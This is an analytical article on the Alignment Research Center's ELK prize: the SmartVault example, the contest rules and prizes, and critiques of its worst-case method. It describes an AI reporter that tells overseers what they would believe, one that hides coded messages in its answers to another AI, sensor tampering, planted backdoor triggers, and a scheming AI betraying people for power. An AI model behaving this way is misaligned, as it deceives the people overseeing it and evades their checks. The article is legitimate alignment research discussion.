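# The Alignment Research Center's ELK prize: criticism of the problem, the method and the results

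## The problem ARC posed and the rules of the contest

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to answer questions truthfully from what it knows, including when people cannot check the answer. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem in a long technical report in December 2021. ARC was then about a year old and had two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. A few weeks after the report, it offered cash prizes for ideas about how to solve the problem.

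### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the running example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. Its sensors and actuators work together in ways too intricate for a person to manage, so an AI operates them while people watch the room through a camera.

The central part of this AI is the *predictor*, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose forecast video rates well. People do not need to follow the actions, as long as they can judge how things look at the end.

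That is also the weak point, because the footage can look good even if the diamond is gone. Suppose that under some plan a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the undisturbed room, and takes the diamond. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond, and people approve the plan. Yet to get the footage right, the predictor almost certainly had to represent the screen somewhere in its internal state, since without the screen the camera would have shown an empty pedestal. This information about the screen is the latent knowledge of the title. It would change everyone's mind about the plan, but they can't get it from the video.

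Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are sensible but do not want to rely on them, because a clever enough plan might fool every sensor. They also dislike having to add more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. They would rather ask the AI, so they attach a *reporter* to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no" while the video looks perfect, people can reject the plan without working out how it fools the cameras.

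### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering it attempts is clumsy enough for people to notice. People label each episode with an answer they are sure of. The hope is that the reporter will then keep answering truthfully in hard cases. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, but they point out that two very different reporters would fit the training data.

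ARC wants the *direct translator*, which outputs what the predictor's internal state implies about the world. The *human simulator* outputs what a person looking at the sensor readings would believe. In an example with invented numbers, the question in each episode is whether the diamond is still there. There are 1,000 training episodes, all labelled correctly, and then 20 later episodes in which tampering fools people.

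| Episodes | What happened | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 in training | Diamond stays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 300 in training | Theft in plain view | No | No | No |
| 20 afterwards | Theft behind a screen | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters match all 1,000 labels, so the labels give no basis for choosing between them. They differ only in the last row, the case people built the reporter to handle.

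Adding the 20 hidden thefts to the training set would make the problem worse, because training would then favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. People would label the thefts "yes", so the direct translator would disagree with 20 of the 1,020 labels, about 2 per cent, and the human simulator with none. ARC mostly set such labelling errors aside because it thought the problem was already hard without them.

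An AI could do this without wanting to deceive anyone, because imitating the person who wrote the labels is a good way to reproduce them. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) adds the practical worry that the two ways of answering give the same answers wherever people understand what is going on, which includes any test they are likely to run. An experimenter could therefore see excellent results and still have the human simulator.

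### Ontology mismatch and the limit on cost

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and use this to specify what each reporter does. Inference in a Bayes net means working out how likely the unseen things are from what has been observed. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point. The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and runs the person's inference on them.

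ARC argues that a predictor could conceivably work like a Bayes net, at least in part, and that a good training method should not fail if it does. ARC does not believe that real neural networks are Bayes nets.

The gap between the two nets is a small case of *ontology mismatch*, in which an AI models the world using different concepts from those people use. An AI might model atoms where a person thinks of solid objects, or forecast social trends from principles that don't refer to individuals' beliefs. Christiano and colleagues consider deep disagreements about physics a useful illustration but unlikely in practice. They worry more about messy mismatches, where the AI's internal workings don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

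The mismatch matters because it can lead training to favour a dishonest reporter. As the predictor grows larger and its model of the world less like a human's, the direct translator, which reports honestly, may become more complex and slower. The human simulator only has to model a person, and that task doesn't grow with the predictor. Past some point the human simulator is both simpler and faster, so a training method that favours simple or fast reporters will favour it. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

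ARC's *competitiveness requirement* is an obstacle to avoiding the mismatch altogether, for example by having AI assistants teach people until they understand everything the predictor does. Under this requirement, a solution must need similar computation to train and similar time to run as an "unaligned benchmark", the same AI built with no provision for truthful answers. It must also do about as well at the original task when nobody is asking it questions.

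Teaching people may fail that test. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The model that explains could easily cost far more to train. A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* met the same objection after suggesting that the AI be rewarded for thinking in human-friendly concepts. The reply was that this might work in practice if the loss of performance were small and developers agreed to accept it, but that ARC was not looking for that kind of solution. Someone who skipped the step could end up with a better predictor and outcompete everyone who took it.

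### Builder and breaker

ARC tests ideas on paper, in a game with two roles, both of which one researcher can play. Christiano and colleagues describe a round as follows.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a way the world could be, in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
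5. The builder may press for details and argue that the case is implausible or contradicts itself.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy. A successful case is called a *counterexample*. It need not be likely, a standard people soon disputed, but it must be clear-cut. The AI must understand the question and give an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, even though it knows better. ARC had no formal definition of "know", which also drew criticism, and relied on examples it thought everyone would find clear.

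Two rounds from the report give the flavour. A builder notices that the human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary, and so proposes to penalise complicated reporters. The breaker makes the predictor enormous, until the dictionary is bigger than the model of a person. A builder then notices that the human simulator, which needs nothing from the predictor except the video and the actions, would work with almost any predictor. So penalise reporters that work with many predictors. The breaker answers with a human simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the predictor it expects, and talks nonsense if it is not. That reporter works with exactly one predictor and is as dishonest as before. (The check adds little complexity if the predictor, however large, has a short description.)

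ARC hoped the game would end either with a strategy that survived every attack and was ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeated every strategy and cast doubt on the intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

### What the contest offered

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the role of builder by proposing training strategies. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for them. A commenter on the post quoted an earlier timetable, under which ARC would judge entries until the end of January and might stop sooner. The commenter disliked the possible early stop, fearing they would do the work and find the contest closed. The deadline became 15 February, though according to another comment, entries would in practice be accepted until the organiser checked his email on the morning of the 16th.

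Entrants had to specify a training strategy that handled all the counterexamples the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had described so far, so that the breaker would have to come up with something new. ARC told them, "You don't need to fully solve the problem in the worst case". Any proposal that ARC thought met this requirement would earn $5,000. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed sufficiently promising or required a new idea to break. Sums in between were for promising ideas that ARC had already considered, and for proposals that brought new counterexamples or clarified the problem in some other way.

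ARC named no larger sum for a complete solution, so under the published terms, solving what ARC considered a central problem of alignment would have earned the same $50,000 as a new idea that took some ingenuity to defeat. ARC also kept the final decision to itself and admitted that the rules of the game were not fully precise.

The counterexamples already on the table came to a demanding list. A proposal had to work in a world with all of these features together, or else show that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with one another:

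- The mismatch between the predictor's concepts and people's can be as severe as the breaker likes.
- The predictor's model can be larger than the human model by any margin.
- Each human concept depends on a sizeable share of the predictor's model, so translation can take any amount of computation.
- Simulating a person's beliefs well is computationally easy.
- The predictor can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out what is true.
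- The predictor's model, though huge, has a short description, as a few physical laws can govern a vast simulation.
- Some tampering looks entirely innocent to people.
- After the tampering, it may be that no further action would reveal it.
- Undetectable tampering need not resemble the detectable kind in any way people could recognise.

The list could also grow during the contest. If several entrants submitted similar ideas, ARC might post a counterexample in the comments, which every later entry also had to address.

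A prize therefore meant that an idea had got past the known objections, though ARC might already have a new one. For example, ARC first gave retroactive prizes to David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000) for earlier proposals, and added the counterexamples to those proposals to the list for everyone else.

The judging in February worked the same way. Several entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, since true answers should be the useful ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that a reporter could pass hidden information to the second AI through its choice of words. Entries that failed to address this objection got an honourable mention, while those that blocked the simple ways of passing information got a prize. ARC described a subtler way to defeat the prize-winning entries,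 in which the reporter hides its message in made-up answers to questions the camera cannot settle, but it awarded the prizes anyway because it considered this a substantive extra assumption about the world. ARC received 197 proposals and in the end gave out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. It conceded that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that failing to win a prize did not consistently reflect a proposal's value.

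Besides collecting strategies, ARC wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, which it described as a major purpose of the contest. Karnofsky said more bluntly that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. He sat on ARC's board and was therefore ineligible for a prize, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

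The dispute comes down to three questions. Did ARC define the problem well enough for anyone to solve it, and can it be solved at all? Should one imaginable failure be enough to reject a proposal that might well work in practice? Did the prizes help newcomers and the research?

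## Was the problem well defined and solvable?

### What counts as knowing

The contest was about getting an AI to report what it knows, yet Christiano and colleagues did not expect a formal definition of knowledge before somebody solved the problem. Until then, they wrote, human judgement would have to decide. In place of a definition they gave the breaker a checklist. Suppose a reporter answers "yes" when the right answer was "no". The case that the AI knew better is strong if all of these hold:

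- The question is plainly about something in the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and it had the same plain meaning throughout training.
- The right and wrong answers are very different.
- The fact has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The AI understands how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases.
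- The fact matters to the AI's original task, so that a different fact would have called for a different output.
- Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the AI scores better because of it.
- In the case at hand, and because of that same feature, the AI's output fits the actual world much better than it would fit a world where the wrong answer was right.

Christiano and colleagues did not offer the checklist's conditions as necessary, so an AI might know something without meeting them. They also had no test for whether an arbitrary system meets them. They could imagine a case that meets every condition even though, intuitively, the AI did not know. The builder would then have to argue about whether it did.

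Christiano and colleagues avoided borderline cases by limiting ELK to "narrow" questions, which have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands what is happening. In one of their examples, the overseers believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while their AI models viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should probably report miasma, because people use that word for a pattern with a real cause, but it should not if someone poisoned the guests. The researchers would never accept a miasma case as a counterexample, though, because the human concept is too crude for an answer to be clearly wrong.

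This vagueness is real, but it is a bigger problem for builders than for breakers. A breaker can show that a strategy fails without defining knowledge, provided the failure is blatant, but a builder who claimed a complete solution would need to know exactly what counts as knowledge, and the checklist doesn't settle that. ARC answered that once people are seriously arguing over whether an AI "really knew", the field will already have made significant progress.

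### An AI of unknown design

A pseudonymous entrant, throwaway8238, argued that "The problem as stated is unsolvable" and built a tiny model to show it. In the model, an AI reads two yes/no registers. One records whether something that looks like a diamond is visible, and the other records whether it is fake. The AI then writes an answer to "Is there a diamond?" People can see the first register and the answer but not the second register, and the training data can contain only what people can see.

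The right answer is "yes" when a diamond is visible and is not a fake. But people cannot tell a real diamond from a fake, so they must label both the same way, and punishing "yes" for fakes punishes it equally for real diamonds. Training could therefore produce the right AI only by luck. throwaway8238 concluded that the answer is "No" for an arbitrary AI and "Possibly" for one built with a particular technique on particular hardware. On this view, the prize-winning ideas mostly worked by assuming some structure without saying so. One of them required a reporter's answers to change smoothly as the world changes, but "smoothly" has a meaning only if the AI's internals have a certain structure.

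ARC's formal problem statement specifies more than this objection assumes. It starts from a given architecture, loss function (the formula that scores a model during training) and optimisation algorithm. The builder may modify the architecture and training procedure and use the model's internals, but can't assume which way of thinking training will produce inside that architecture. throwaway8238 read the loss function as a black box, which the statement does not support. Another forum user replied that the tiny model had removed whatever made the problem hopeful, since two yes/no registers leave no pattern to extrapolate from simple cases to complicated ones.

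The impossibility argument holds for the tiny model but doesn't carry over to ELK. It is stronger as a criticism of how the problem was explained. throwaway8238 found that the prose, examples and formal statement could be read in several ways, and had trouble working out which assumptions about the AI were allowed.

### Two questions with the same answers

Another entrant imagined two worlds. In one, people who ask "Is there a diamond in the room?" mean the question literally. In the other, they mean "Do I believe there is a diamond in the room?" Neither group can construct a training case in which the two questions have different answers, so both produce identical training sets. Only a prior assumption about which reporters to prefer, supplied by the designer, can therefore favour the direct translator.

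Christiano and colleagues had already reached much the same conclusion. After trying several ways of enriching the training data, they wrote that they would need a regulariser or an inductive bias, meaning a penalty or built-in preference that favours some reporters over others that fit the data equally well. One candidate was a penalty on computation, which could favour the direct translator because it may be able to look up results the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to work out what a person would infer. The breaker answers that the inferences needed in training might be easy, so the simulator would use less computation than a translator working from an enormous predictor. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left more hope than the earlier ones, because a well-chosen dataset with harder inference problems might still make the simulator use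 more computation than the translator.

The objection therefore shows a difficulty, but it doesn't make the problem less well defined. All learning from examples has some version of the gap. Photographs labelled "cat" and "dog" never rule out that the labeller had some other distinction in mind, yet classifiers learn the intended one. ELK is harder than classifying cats and dogs because the rival reporter models the process that produced the labels.

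### Would a solution prove too much?

Alex Flint and co-authors tried to turn this difficulty into an impossibility result. Their target in *Implications of automated ontology identification* was the part of ELK that consists of finding how an AI's concepts correspond to people's. They supposed that a method for doing this exists and that it comes with two guarantees. It never produces a reporter that says "yes" when the truth is "no", and its reporter says "yes" to at least one case outside the "easy set", the cases people can label perfectly. The method then seems to feed itself:

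1. People label cases from the easy set.
2. The method returns a reporter that says "yes" to some case outside the set. Its "yes" is never wrong, so that case now has a certain label.
3. People add the case to the easy set, train a new predictor and reporter, and repeat.

If the process can always continue, it stops only when every case has the right answer. A small set of labels about plain facts would then have produced an oracle, even for situations strange enough to make people revise their concepts. Flint and co-authors argue that such revisions depend on what people value. In the discussion of the post, one of them described robotic surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. Nobody would mind if the same were done to a diamond. Labels about plain facts contain nothing about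 that difference, so it is unclear how the method would have learned it.

Some readers objected that the set should never have included ambiguous cases, which ARC's narrow version already excludes, and that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" and leave the planner to choose plans with a clear outcome. Others objected that repetition cannot create information the original labels lacked. The reply was that this is why the argument's conclusion looks absurd, and that the absurdity counts against the guarantees.

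The weakest step seems to be "if the process can always continue". Every round needs a new predictor whose internals happen to contain a simple, safe rule for at least one more case. Assuming this is close to assuming the oracle at the outset, and ELK does not require that assumption. The argument also depends heavily on the guarantee being perfect. If each new label were 99 per cent reliable and the errors were independent, a chain of 100 new labels would be entirely correct only about 37 per cent of the time. Flint and co-authors acknowledged that they had no formal impossibility result and had not shown that the process converges.

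Their argument does call the word "unambiguous" into question. A reporter that stops where human concepts no longer apply has to recognise where those concepts stop applying, and they argue that this already takes knowledge of what people care about.

### A hard case or a simplification?

ARC's counterexamples assume that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net. One reader understood why ARC might test an AI of this kind, but asked why a Bayes net was a sensible model of human beings. ARC's side answered that this choice extends the worst-case assumption. They said that people don't reason this way, but that a world where they did would be logically and physically possible, and alignment should not fail there.

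The reader then pointed out a tension with ARC's other claim, that a messier and more realistic picture of human reasoning would not make ELK easier. If that claim is right, the Bayes net isn't the worst case, and a strategy that handles it may fail on something else.

ARC accepted this. It expected that a strategy that worked for Bayes nets might well face new counterexamples involving people who think differently, which it would then work on. It also considered a few other simple models, such as deduction from axioms, and found that essentially the same counterexamples applied. Builders could use human abilities that the Bayes net leaves out, such as learning by experiment.

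The Bayes net is thus a simplification that works in one direction. A strategy that fails on it has failed the worst-case standard. One that passes has cleared a single hurdle, and "works in the worst case" would be far too strong a description. (The symmetry between the two nets is also a little misleading. If an AI really worked as a Bayes net, someone could print the net out and study it, whereas nobody knows what the human one would look like.)

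### If cost were no object

Some entrants asked whether ARC considered ELK solved without the competitiveness requirement. One asked for a single example of a strategy that fails only because it is uncompetitive, which would have shown how a strategy could escape the counterexamples.

The nearest candidate is to have AI assistants teach people everything the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues objected that this would be too expensive, and an unlimited budget would remove that objection. But it would not remove the problems they had set aside. They assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest, while warning that there might be no viable way to train such assistants safely.

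Christiano and colleagues also considered a shortcut in which people receive the best predictive Bayes net and try to make sense of it, as if the aliens who simulate our universe had handed over the source code. Discovering the code could take people tens of thousands of years, but matching it to everyday objects might take only a few, and the right match might be obvious once found. Christiano and colleagues still wanted to describe how people would recognise the correct match for any net, even by a procedure too slow ever to run. Without that description, they considered themselves back where they started. This suggests that allowing procedures too slow to run makes ELK easier without clearly solving it, and it did not give entrants the clean example they had asked for.

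### How pessimistic a counterexample may be

The most substantial complaint about the problem's definition concerns the grading. A breaker may describe unlikely worlds, but ARC treated some unlikely assumptions as already granted and others as new, and who won money depended on this distinction. The proposal to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI is an example.

One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same. But a dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and making up a different story each time. Entrants therefore proposed to reward only *useful* variation, measured by how much the answers helped a second AI with its task, usually guessing the predictor's internal state. Random stories should help very little, especially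 if the second AI has limited computing power.

In the simpler of the two replies in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the reporter hides a message in its phrasing or encodes one in answers that people can't check. For example, if there are 20 independent yes/no questions of that kind and the true answer is "yes" 90 per cent of the time (the numbers are invented), honest answers carry about 9.4 bits of information in total, because the second AI could have guessed most of them. Answers used purely as code can carry 20 bits, so the reporter does better by lying. ARC gave entries defeated by this reply only an honourable mention, worth $1,000, because it judged that such channels are essentially always available.

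Better entries required answers to be consistent with one another, and either removed variation in wording or allowed only a few possible answers. Hiding a message then takes much more computation. ARC replied that the reporter could still choose among complete, consistent stories about the world and encode the message in which story it chose. For example, a story might include arbitrary details about the far side of the moon. Banning irrelevant questions would fix that case, but where tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant details open, including whether any tampering took place.

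ARC conceded that hiding messages this way might not be computationally feasible. These entries earned their prizes because ARC counted the assumption that it was feasible as a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption".

The same problem came up elsewhere in the judging. Some entries penalised reporters for reading too many of the predictor's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally. The counterexample to these entries had the same structure as one the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already published but was not technically the same, and ARC called it somewhat ambiguous whether such entries deserved a prize. Most of them had other ingredients that settled the question. Another approach compressed the predictor's state, aiming to keep what the reporter needs for answering questions and discard what it needs for guessing people's beliefs. The most naive form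 of ARC's objection required enumerating every possible world, and ARC was unsure whether any feasible version existed.

Nobody had a scale for measuring pessimism, and an entrant would have struggled to predict from the published list how pessimistic the judges would consider a counterexample. This vagueness in the contest's rules affected the size of the awards more than the verdict on the ideas, since even the prize-winning versions of the second-AI proposal had a counterexample.

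### Doubts and hopes about a solution

One forum post rejected the whole enterprise as yak shaving, programmers' slang for an endless series of small chores that must be done before the real one. Its writer saw a hundred pages of caveats that never addressed the central worry, that a sufficiently smart AI can do whatever it likes. The writer argued that people who can't trust the AI have no reason to trust its answer about the diamond.

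A commenter replied that the causal diagrams were only there for concreteness, and that much of the length went on explaining why naive strategies fail. The post is right that an answer is only as reliable as the training behind it, but that is the problem ARC posed. Another entrant objected more narrowly that some facts cannot be verified by any sensor humans could understand, and that eliciting those facts is fundamentally impossible.

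However, Christiano and colleagues could at least say what an honest reporter would compute in the Bayes net case, and they saw no reason why it would be forced to lie. They lacked a way to make training produce it. They had first thought that the main difficulty of ELK was finding *any* loss function that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. By the time they published, several of their techniques seemed to do this in the simplest version of the problem, and they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental obstacle or only a series of technical ones. They also knew of no counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental obstacle.

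The three disagreed about the odds. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent. He gave a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year, enough to change the picture qualitatively.

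## Should a proposal have to work in the worst case?

### Christiano's case for the standard

Christiano thought ELK had only an even chance of being solvable in the worst case, but he still considered the standard a good bet, partly because it lets researchers test ideas without building anything. He had argued earlier in 2021 that most safety methods depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow. He wanted a method that would prevent an AI from strategically deceiving people and resisting correction, whatever those facts turn out to be. He therefore rejected an algorithm as soon as he could tell a plausible story in which it produced such an AI or cost too much to compete.

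He admitted that this standard might be impossible to meet. But thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is usually quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and the stories can use simple, extreme cases that are easy to reason about. An algorithm that works in those cases also has a fair chance of working on AI systems nobody has designed yet.

A story can be strange, but it must not contradict itself. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts video by simulating every atom, then realised this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He rewrote the story with a less detailed but still alien model, and the difficulty came back.

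People objected that real networks would never reason in such tidy ways. Christiano agreed, but he doubted that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning, and he had seen no proposal that relied on complexity to work. He wanted theory and experiments to go on in parallel, because he thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

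### Which kind of pessimism ELK needs

People assume the worst for different reasons, and Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought they often confused them. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) he separated these:

- An adversary is looking for your mistakes, as an unaligned AI might.
- Most of the available options are bad, so even an undirected choice will probably be bad.
- You want a solution general enough to work under any conditions.
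- You think disaster is unlikely, so your work matters most in the worlds that are worse than you expect.
- A hundred separate things could go wrong, each of them improbable.
- People tend to be too optimistic about plans.

ELK defends the worst-case requirement mainly on the grounds that a solution should be general. Shlegeris compares this to cryptography, where the designer of a secure messaging scheme assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message. Eavesdropping may be rare, but a scheme that withstands it all the time also works when nobody is listening. Someone who reasons this way can agree that a counterexample is far-fetched and still count it against a proposal. However, this defence fails if somebody shows that the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible.

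Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training, doesn't search for a dishonest reporter as an adversary would. Shlegeris points out that without an adversary, it matters how common the bad models are, not whether one exists, and a counterexample doesn't show how common they are.

However, the SmartVault contains a search that could exploit a reporter's errors. Suppose it considers a million plans, ten of which would fool both the cameras and the reporter (the numbers are invented). A plan picked at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of the ten. But if those ten also have the best-looking predicted footage, the search will always pick one of them. An error that is very rare across all plans may therefore still matter a great deal, so the adversarial reason partly applies to ELK too.

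### A rule that failed on sentences

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers should change little when the world changes little. To illustrate this, the Alignment Research Center imagined a robber who repeatedly steals the diamond behind a screen, halving the time it takes to put the screen up with each attempt. The screen takes 1 second to go up on the first attempt. On the tenth, it takes 1/512 of a second and goes up between two camera frames, so the footage shows nothing wrong.

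Almost the same thing happens in the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers. The human simulator reports the diamond missing nine times and then reports it safe. A simple penalty would divide the change in the answer by the change in the world. If "missing" counts as 0 and "safe" as 1, the simulator's answer changes by 1 while the screen time changes by 1/512 of a second, so the simulator's penalty is 512 and the direct translator's is zero.

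A general training method isn't given screen time as the thing to measure, so the obvious substitute is how far the predictor's activations have moved. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to "The diamond is on the pedestal" reverses its meaning, so a tiny change inside the predictor reverses the direct translator's answer. The direct translator is then penalized heavily, and the human simulator can easily look smoother.

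One possible repair is to make the predictor learn a smoother representation, such as one that develops continuously over time. ARC wasn't sure that such a representation always exists. Even in simple physics, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC had found no version of the rule that avoided these problems.

This refutes the claim that the rule favours the direct translator for every predictor that training might produce. The rule might still help with the networks people actually train, since in those the ninth and tenth thefts might lie close together while "diamond" and "no diamond" lie far apart. An experimenter could check this in a simulated vault where the truth is known, by measuring whether honest answers change less between neighbouring internal states than a person's beliefs would. A good result wouldn't satisfy ARC,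 because a later network might be organised differently, but a developer would want to know about it. The rule might also be an exception to Christiano's view that methods that fail on simple reasoning rarely work on complicated reasoning, because it fails on a tidy list of sentences but might work on a messy network.

Other counterexamples were closer to practice. Several entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, and adjusting an honest reporter a little at each step. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so. But a predictor might begin to mix in a second, quite different way of forecasting, with little weight at first. An honest reporter would need a whole new part to translate this second method, and it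 might be easier to add a human simulator instead. The reporter would then be honest about only part of the predictor's knowledge, and experimenters can look for that failure.

### Ranking proposals by risk

One contest participant, in a review posted under the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, found it strange to reject a proposal because of a single counterexample, and thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of misalignment. The reviewer wanted ARC to discuss cases of medium difficulty and to say, for example, that an idea raised the chance of getting the direct translator by about 2 per cent. They also asked what ARC would do if it still had no worst-case solution and believed that human-level AI was two years away.

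The reviewer is right that, for anyone who has to deploy an AI, a method that lowers the risk is worth having even if someone can imagine it failing. But it is unclear how anyone would arrive at the 2 per cent figure, because a human simulator would do just as well in any test that people can grade.

Estimating each method's risk separately can also miss a weakness they share. Suppose a developer combines five methods, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 40 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five fail about 1 per cent of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance of losing all five is still 40 per cent. ARC found many shared reasons for failure when it judged the entries. A range of entries would fail if simulating a person were much easier than translating the predictor's model. Several others tried to recognise a human simulator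 by how easily it could be adapted to predict people, and all of them could be defeated by a simulator whose code is scrambled so that nobody can adapt it.

Counterexamples are a good way to find out why proposals fail together, which a ranking alone might not reveal. That is a reason to keep looking for them, but not to discard every proposal that has one. Christiano expected a method that looked good on paper to still need a great deal of practical work, so his case for starting with theory is weakest in the two-year scenario.

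### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought ELK left out the hardest part of alignment. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he described a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its alignment does not. He wrote his objections as dialogues with imaginary researchers and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals.

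Soares had two main worries about ELK. The first was that an AI might gain abilities in ways other than gradient descent, much as people's technological knowledge accumulated in their culture rather than their genes. Researchers who spotted a bad tendency might then be unable to train it away quickly. The second was that the AI's concepts might suddenly become unreadable. He imagined scientists who scan mammals' brains throughout evolution and understand vision quite well, until one species invents language and abstract mathematics. If the reporter kept up with such a change, something would also have to keep it honest. He concluded that the plan mostly assumed the hard problem away.

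Christiano replied that the worry about unreadable concepts amounted to saying that ELK might be unsolvable. ARC wanted to update the reporter along with the predictor, so that each training step would begin with a good reporter, rather than have a separate AI decipher a fully trained predictor. Soares's charge that ARC assumed the difficulty away doesn't hold, because ARC let the breaker make the ontology mismatch as severe as they liked, though ARC may have been unable to solve the problem in that form.

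The reply is weaker on abilities that an AI gains outside gradient descent. Christiano listed several ways this could happen: the AI might search for plans internally, patterns of thought that gain influence might crowd out others, or the AI might work out better ways to think or deploy new algorithms. He thought some of these were real problems but none were fatal. He hoped that an AI that was aligned up to that point would try to stay aligned, but he gave no method for ensuring it. The contest's requirements covered none of these cases, so a strategy could have met every requirement and still failed in the way Soares feared.

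Christiano's main complaint was that the sharp left turn was too vague to work on. He wanted Soares to describe what the AI might be computing and why an accurate reporter would stop being accurate. The researcher John Wentworth objected that if the hard part is finding a faithful concrete version of the problem, a method that starts from concrete versions will miss it. He would look for a common pattern behind the failures of many strategies and mostly ignore strategies that did not address that pattern. He also thought Christiano's approach would overlook unknown dangers and was the opposite of the "security mindset" of looking for unexamined assumptions.

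Christiano replied by imagining a cryptographer who discovers that messages are open to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone sits between two correspondents and impersonates each to the other. The cryptographer starts improving the way people distribute encryption keys. A sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard, not this particular attack. Christiano granted that better key distribution wouldn't solve security, but he thought people with a good security mindset spend most of their time on concrete risks. He was happy to look for a deeper pattern once there were examples to draw it from. He said there were no such examples for the sharp left turn, because existing strategies failed earlier and for simpler reasons.

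This is a good answer to the charge that concrete work misses the point, but a weaker one to the worry about unknown dangers. Another reader suggested adding an engineer who builds quantum computers for the US National Security Agency. A quantum computer could undermine an assumption behind the whole system, even if the cryptographer had dealt carefully with the known attacks. Cryptographers also have precise definitions of security, which ELK lacked. Christiano had pointed out that cryptography also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and that the definitions came later. If ARC's method was working the same way, its stories should eventually have turned into definitions too.

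### What ARC did next

By the end of 2022, ARC had changed its approach but kept the worst-case standard. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposed looking for unusual causes instead of translating everything the predictor knows:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe.
2. Find an explanation, from the predictor's internal workings, of why it forecasts those images. Light might be reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, for example.
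3. When a new plan also leads to a forecast of a safe diamond, check whether the same explanation still applies.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the old explanation for it fails. To detect the swap this way, ARC needed a definition of "explanation" that a computer could use. It did not expect proofs about large networks to be possible, so it turned to heuristic arguments, which give good reasons for a conclusion but can be overturned by further considerations. ARC thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible. It also encouraged experiments, such as planting a hidden trigger in a network and testing whether a method notices when an input sets it off.

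David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, published a long critique after leaving. He pointed out that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. But if researchers also accept without explanation that the model behaves well when asked, they have explained nothing that matters for safety, and he saw no clear place to draw the line. He also expected false alarms when the diamond was safe for a very unusual reason, such as the vault's AI using tiny robots to fight off a robber's tiny robots. He suspected that even an unfamiliar drill might set off the alarm. The method could also miss a real betrayal, because an AI that had been scheming all along might betray people for its usual reason, to gain power.

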